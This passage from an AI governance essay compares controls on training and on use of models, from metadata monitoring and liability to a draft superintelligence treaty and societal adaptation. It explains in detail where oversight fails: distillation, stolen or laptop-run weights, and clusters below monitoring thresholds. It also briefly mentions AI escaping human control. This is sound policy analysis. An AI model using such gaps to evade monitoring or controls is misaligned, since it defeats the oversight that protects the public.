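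One answer to the privacy objection is to monitor only metadata, such as the account, the time and the number of tokens. Providers already collect these data for billing. They can reveal resale or a distillation campaign, where the volume of use is suspicious. They would rarely reveal someone who asks a few questions about a pathogen, because the metadata look the same as for harmless questions.

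Another option is to check only large users. Providers already sort customers by how much they use. Anthropic's lowest paid tier allows 30,000 input tokens a minute, or about 43 million a day, and its highest allows up to 10 million a minute. A regulator could require full identity checks for the upper tiers and exempt most small firms. This would suit harms that grow with scale, such as mass fraud, but it would miss an attacker who needs only one good answer.

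A third possibility is for an automated filter to read every request, delete the harmless ones immediately and keep only those it flags for a person to review. This would protect privacy better, and the provider could run the filter inside a protected machine so that its own staff could not read unflagged requests. Ansari thinks such machines can preserve privacy in principle, but no legal framework yet requires companies to use them this way. Innocent people whose requests the filter flagged by mistake would still lose some privacy, so the provider would need a short time limit for deleting those records too.

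### Laws against the harmful act

Hacking, fraud, extortion and making biological weapons are crimes in most countries, whatever tools the offender uses. These laws apply equally to someone who runs an open-weight model at home and to a customer of Anthropic, and they require nothing of people who use models lawfully. They are the only rules discussed here that do not depend on a chip supplier, a developer or a cloud company.

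The weakness of criminal penalties is that they take effect after the harm. Hackers linked to ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to force the company to pay. A conviction would not make those records private again. The threat of prison deters some people, but only if they expect the police to find them.

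AI is making attackers harder to identify. Anthropic warns that investigators can no longer infer who is behind an attack from its sophistication, because one person with an AI model can now run a campaign that used to need a skilled team. Anthropic also traced a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and could describe it in detail because the spies had used Claude. Had they run an open-weight model on their own servers, investigators would have had only the traces left in the victims' systems. Even if investigators fully identified the Russian state agents responsible, those agents would be unlikely to face a foreign court.

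Courts can also order companies to pay for harm that their products or negligence cause. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation without proving negligence. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts may have to decide whether the exemption covers weights that a company gives away to attract customers to its paid service.

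Liability can prevent some harm, because a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to test its model and watch for misuse. It can also give the company a reason to hide its mistakes. Aviation deals with this by separating safety reports from liability and giving investigations to a body independent of both the airlines and their regulator. Ansari recommends studying this arrangement for AI. The prospect of damages is a weak incentive to prevent the worst harms, since a pandemic, for example, would cost far more than any developer could pay.

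## Combining rules on creation with rules on use

Prison sentences and damages come after the harm, so a government that wants to prevent harm also needs earlier controls. It can regulate how developers create a model, how people use it, or both. The effect of doing both depends on who holds the weights and where the model runs.

### Four cases

| Lever | Closed model served by its developer | Weights stolen by a well-equipped state | Open weights in a commercial data centre | Small distilled model on a laptop |
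|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training rules | Work | Work only before the theft | Work only before publication | Miss the student, which is below every threshold |
| Weight security | Works | Has failed | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Control of outputs | Works | No effect | Works if the host runs the model for its customers | Works only while the student's developer is collecting a closed teacher's answers |
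| Chips for inference | Limit the size of the service | Limit the number of copies | Limit large services | No effect |
| Provider duties | Work | No effect | Bind the host, if the law covers it | No effect |
| Laws on conduct | Work | Rarely reach the state's agents | Work if police identify the user | Work if police identify the user |
| Who or what governments can still reach | Every user, through one company | Copies beyond what the state's own chips can run | Every customer of that host | One offender at a time |

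When a developer serves a closed model, rules on creation and rules on use support each other. If testing before release misses a dangerous ability, the provider can add a filter later. If the filter fails, the provider can close accounts or withdraw the model. These measures all act through one company and affect every user, as the June export letter to Anthropic did. Distillation is the main way the model's abilities can still escape, because the provider sells answers to customers it doesn't know.

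A state that has stolen the weights can ignore duties on developers and providers, but other governments can still restrict its supply of chips. Suppose it has 10,000 H100s. At 16 chips for each copy of a trillion-parameter model, it can run 625 copies and hold about 310,000 conversations at once. If export controls had halved its supply, it could run only 312 copies. That would hamper an effort to automate its research, but not a search for software flaws in a rival's power grid.

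A data centre that runs an open-weight model for its customers can check their identities, filter answers and close accounts. But a customer it turns away can try another host, or rent 16 chips for about $48 an hour and run an unfiltered copy. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that nobody monitors copies on private systems, so training rules have to take effect before the weights are published.

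A distilled model running on a laptop is the hardest case to govern. Distilling R1's reasoning into a 14-billion-parameter student model took about 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Even with the base model's pretraining, the total was roughly 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth of the EU's threshold. At 4 bits per parameter, the student takes up 7 gigabytes, so it can run on a laptop without a cloud account. If a thousand people run it this way, each has a separate copy, and they share no provider.

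Rules on creation and rules on use can cover each other's gaps as long as users access the model through a company. Neither covers someone who has the weights and runs a single copy on their own hardware, because the model already exists and there is no provider for rules on use to bind.

### When one control can replace another

Ansari has tried to state more generally when a government can regulate one stage instead of the other. The analysis compares the 20 mechanisms for governing models in use with the 20 hardware mechanisms in Ansari's earlier taxonomy.

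Nine of the inference mechanisms are "parallel", meaning a hardware mechanism does much the same job. For example, a model provider can check who is behind an account, and a cloud company can check who is renting a training cluster. Three more are "layered", because they depend on a hardware mechanism. A provider that must process European requests in Europe, for instance, needs location verification to prove where its chips are. Seven, including output filters and limits on an agent's tools, have no hardware counterpart. The last, a cryptographic proof of what a model computed, needs different mathematics for training and inference.

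Ansari's conditional substitution principle concerns the nine parallel mechanisms. A control at one stage covers about as much as its counterpart at the other if two conditions hold:

- most of the regulated activity happens at the stage where the control applies;
- developers can replace training compute with inference compute, or the reverse, only to a limited extent.

Suppose a law requires identity checks on anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, because models of that size can plan cyberattacks. If the ability comes almost entirely from training, the checks identify every organisation that can build such a model. But if a developer can train with 10²⁴ FLOP and make up the difference by using far more compute on each task, the checks miss that developer. Controls on inference can likewise be evaded through training. A user whose provider limits how long a model may work on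 a problem could collect the model's best answers and fine-tune a smaller model to solve similar problems quickly. A control on inference would not detect that short training step.

Ansari concludes that the layered mechanisms become more important when either condition fails. Training and inference both need chips, so nobody can escape hardware controls by moving work between the two stages. Ansari therefore regards inference controls as an addition to hardware controls, not a replacement.

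The argument about leaks is sound, and the second condition already fails in mathematics and programming, where extra inference can replace a great deal of training. But Ansari reached the principle by matching descriptions of mechanisms, without measuring how much each one covers. Ansari also calls the choice of stage a policy decision rather than a technical one, which understates the practical difference between checking the identities of the few dozen companies that do large training runs and checking those of the millions of people who have model accounts.

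Ansari leaves models run on laptops to hardware governance, but current chip controls do not track laptops. One of the three layered mechanisms, a hardware-backed certificate for each output, also still needs years of research.

### A draft treaty that covers both stages

The most detailed proposal for international control of both the creation and use of AI is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every intellectual task, would cause human extinction if developers built it before learning how to control it. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and each could veto decisions by the coalition's technical body.

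| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from approved exceptions |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned, apart from approved exceptions |
| Training with more than 10²² FLOP but below these limits | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without oversight |
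| Holding a cluster larger than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining used almost ten times the treaty's limit for new models, but the treaty would leave existing models in use. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop people using those with published weights. They think governments could still prevent large modifications, so the treaty sets a separate limit on further training.

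Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them. Large data centres could stay where they were, under the same owners. The owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.

Before a training run that needed approval, inspectors would receive all the code and training data, and an estimate of the compute. They would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list, and they could ask for copies of the model during training. At data centres that run finished models, they could install cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and require the operator to declare what the chips were doing. They could rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also slow the links between chips so that the chips could serve users but not train a large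 model. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

Scher and colleagues say it is far easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. Models are now considerably more capable, and an open-weight model can build working attacks on recent versions of Firefox. Scher and colleagues accept that once developers have trained a model whose use could cause catastrophe, governments would also have to control inference, with more invasive measures.

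The cluster limit would also let one copy of a trillion-parameter model run unmonitored, because monitoring would start only above 16 H100s. Unlike the American rule on remote access, the limit counts memory as well as speed, so an owner of H200s could keep only nine outside the system, though nine are still enough for one copy. Some distillation would not be covered either, because training a 32-billion-parameter student on R1's samples takes about a twelfth of the compute that would require approval.

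Better training methods would widen these gaps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same abilities out of reach of unmonitored clusters, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. The treaty would therefore also ban research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues call this ban regrettable but necessary.

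### Cost, power and participation

The treaty would delay useful models, hurt AI companies and financial markets, and require the United States to give up its lead. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks, arguing that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that no other industry would be allowed to run such a risk. They would also exempt safe applications such as medical technology and self-driving cars, and introduce the treaty in stages.

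This reply is convincing if a government believes the estimate. But a government worried mainly about cyberattacks or terrorism would be stopping most AI progress while letting people run published models that can already help attackers.

Critics also fear that the treaty would concentrate power. It would gather chips in monitored facilities, let governments interview and track AI researchers, and give two governments the leading role. Its proponents answer that the present course is worse, because the first company to build a superintelligence that obeyed it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and oversight by several countries as safeguards. But their comparison depends on superintelligence being near, and it doesn't show that anything would effectively check a government that misused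 its new powers.

Incomplete participation is probably the most serious practical problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause might gain a couple of years before somebody else did. They expect the two countries to persuade nearly all others to join, partly because members could keep buying and using AI chips. Countries that stayed out would lose their chip supplies and might face sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a data centre that they believed was developing superintelligence.

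That threat might deter a government from cheating, but a mistaken intelligence report could start a war. The attacking country would have to publish its reasons, and the treaty's council would review whether the attack was justified. Small secret clusters would also be hard to find. The authors think intelligence agencies could locate sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. They acknowledge that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to sign.

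### Preparing during the delay

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner starts from the opposite assumption, that dangerous abilities will spread whatever governments do. She distinguishes two possible policy targets. A "frontier target" is the most advanced model at any given time, which will always need a great deal of compute. A "fixed-capability target" is a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, which becomes cheaper to develop every year. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

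Toner calls the time between the first warning of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to prepare defences. They can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. She therefore supports some restrictions on access, as long as their purpose is to gain time. She still favours chip controls aimed at frontier training, and doesn't think adaptation would work against an AI system that escaped human control.

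*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what a society could do with the time. It traces a harm through five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Rules on developers and providers mostly act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three through what the paper calls avoidance, defence and remedy.

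Suppose a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping staff contact details private (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise such emails and restrict who can open sensitive files (defence). If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted among the real ones make the stolen data less useful (remedy). For an attack on a power grid, remedies include backup generators at hospitals and practising how to restart the grid. These measures work equally well whether the attacker used Claude, a stolen model or a model running on a laptop.

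Bernardi and colleagues want governments to assess risks, choose responses, measure the results and repeat. They recognise that this can be slow. Societies, for example, took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking. The process also works poorly against sudden, irreversible harm.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on adaptation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that restricting models gains a few months at most, and that governments wanting more time would have to license open-weight models and perhaps restrict where researchers may work. They also point out that for years automatic tools have searched for software flaws at a scale no human can match, and that defenders made good use of these tools even though anyone could download them. But they admit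 that attackers had a clear advantage for a time when computer worms first spread, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

Scher and colleagues object that some technologies permanently favour attackers, and that even where defenders eventually win, they may lose badly at first. Both sides could accept delaying the most dangerous models and using the time to prepare. They disagree about how long the delay must last and how much freedom governments should give up for it.

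### Harms that need one copy and harms that need many

Chip controls help most against harms that require a lot of computing. The estimates below use the earlier figures for a trillion-parameter model on H100s.

| Activity | Chips needed | Main defence once the weights have spread |
|---|---|---|
| Building an attack on one program | 16 or fewer | Fixing the flaw first |
| Getting advice on making a pathogen | 16 or fewer | Controls on materials, disease detection and treatment |
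| Writing 5.8 million deceptive emails a day | 16 | Email filters, staff training and account security |
| Running 10,000 research agents with long contexts | About 2,600 | Chip controls |
| Holding a million conversations at once | 32,000 | Chip controls and provider duties |

Large-scale fraud doesn't need a large data centre. Sixteen chips writing 40 tokens per second for each of 500 conversations produce 20,000 tokens per second. That is enough to write about 67 emails of 300 tokens every second, or to hold some 24,000 half-hour conversations a day with victims. The criminals' main difficulty is reaching victims and collecting the money, and email companies and banks can make both harder.

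Chip controls can delay a rival's automated research or limit a mass service even after the rival has copied the weights. Running 10,000 research agents, for example, would take more than three times the computing power that a Chinese company can rent abroad without triggering the American licence rule. The controls do much less to prevent a harm that needs only one good answer from the model.

Software defenders can address some of these harms in time. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes how companies including Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used early access to Claude Mythos to find and fix flaws. A lead of a few weeks may have been enough for them. Open-weight models take roughly half a year to reach the same cyber ability, so a well-staffed software company has a reasonable chance of fixing its flaws before then.

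Most organisations only install other people's software, and they need longer to fix flaws. An analysis in Lawfare finds that AI has so far sped up the discovery of flaws much more than the development of repairs, and that system administrators must still install each repair without interrupting their users. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reaches the same conclusion about the months after Mythos appeared. A hospital with old equipment may still be vulnerable when the buffer ends. It would also face better attacks while it was still repairing the old flaws. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the British government estimated in 2026 that AI cyber abilities were doubling every four months, twice as fast as before.

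The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called for urgent defensive action in June 2026. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes this as a sign that the agencies no longer think governments can keep powerful offensive abilities away from malicious users.

Biological defence takes much longer. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that governments can't develop vaccines, build disease monitoring and stockpile protective equipment within a few weeks of a warning, and they consider perfect protection against pathogens nearly impossible. A single successful attack could kill a great many people, and a country could not undo the harm by installing a fix.

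An attacker would still have to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and learn practical skills that a model can't fully supply. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore recommend checking orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI. Governments could introduce these checks sooner than new vaccines. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. Half a year between a closed model and an open one is too short to build most of the defences against this kind of harm, so governments have to start before any model shows the ability. For the same reason, delaying publication of the weights helps more here than it does for software.
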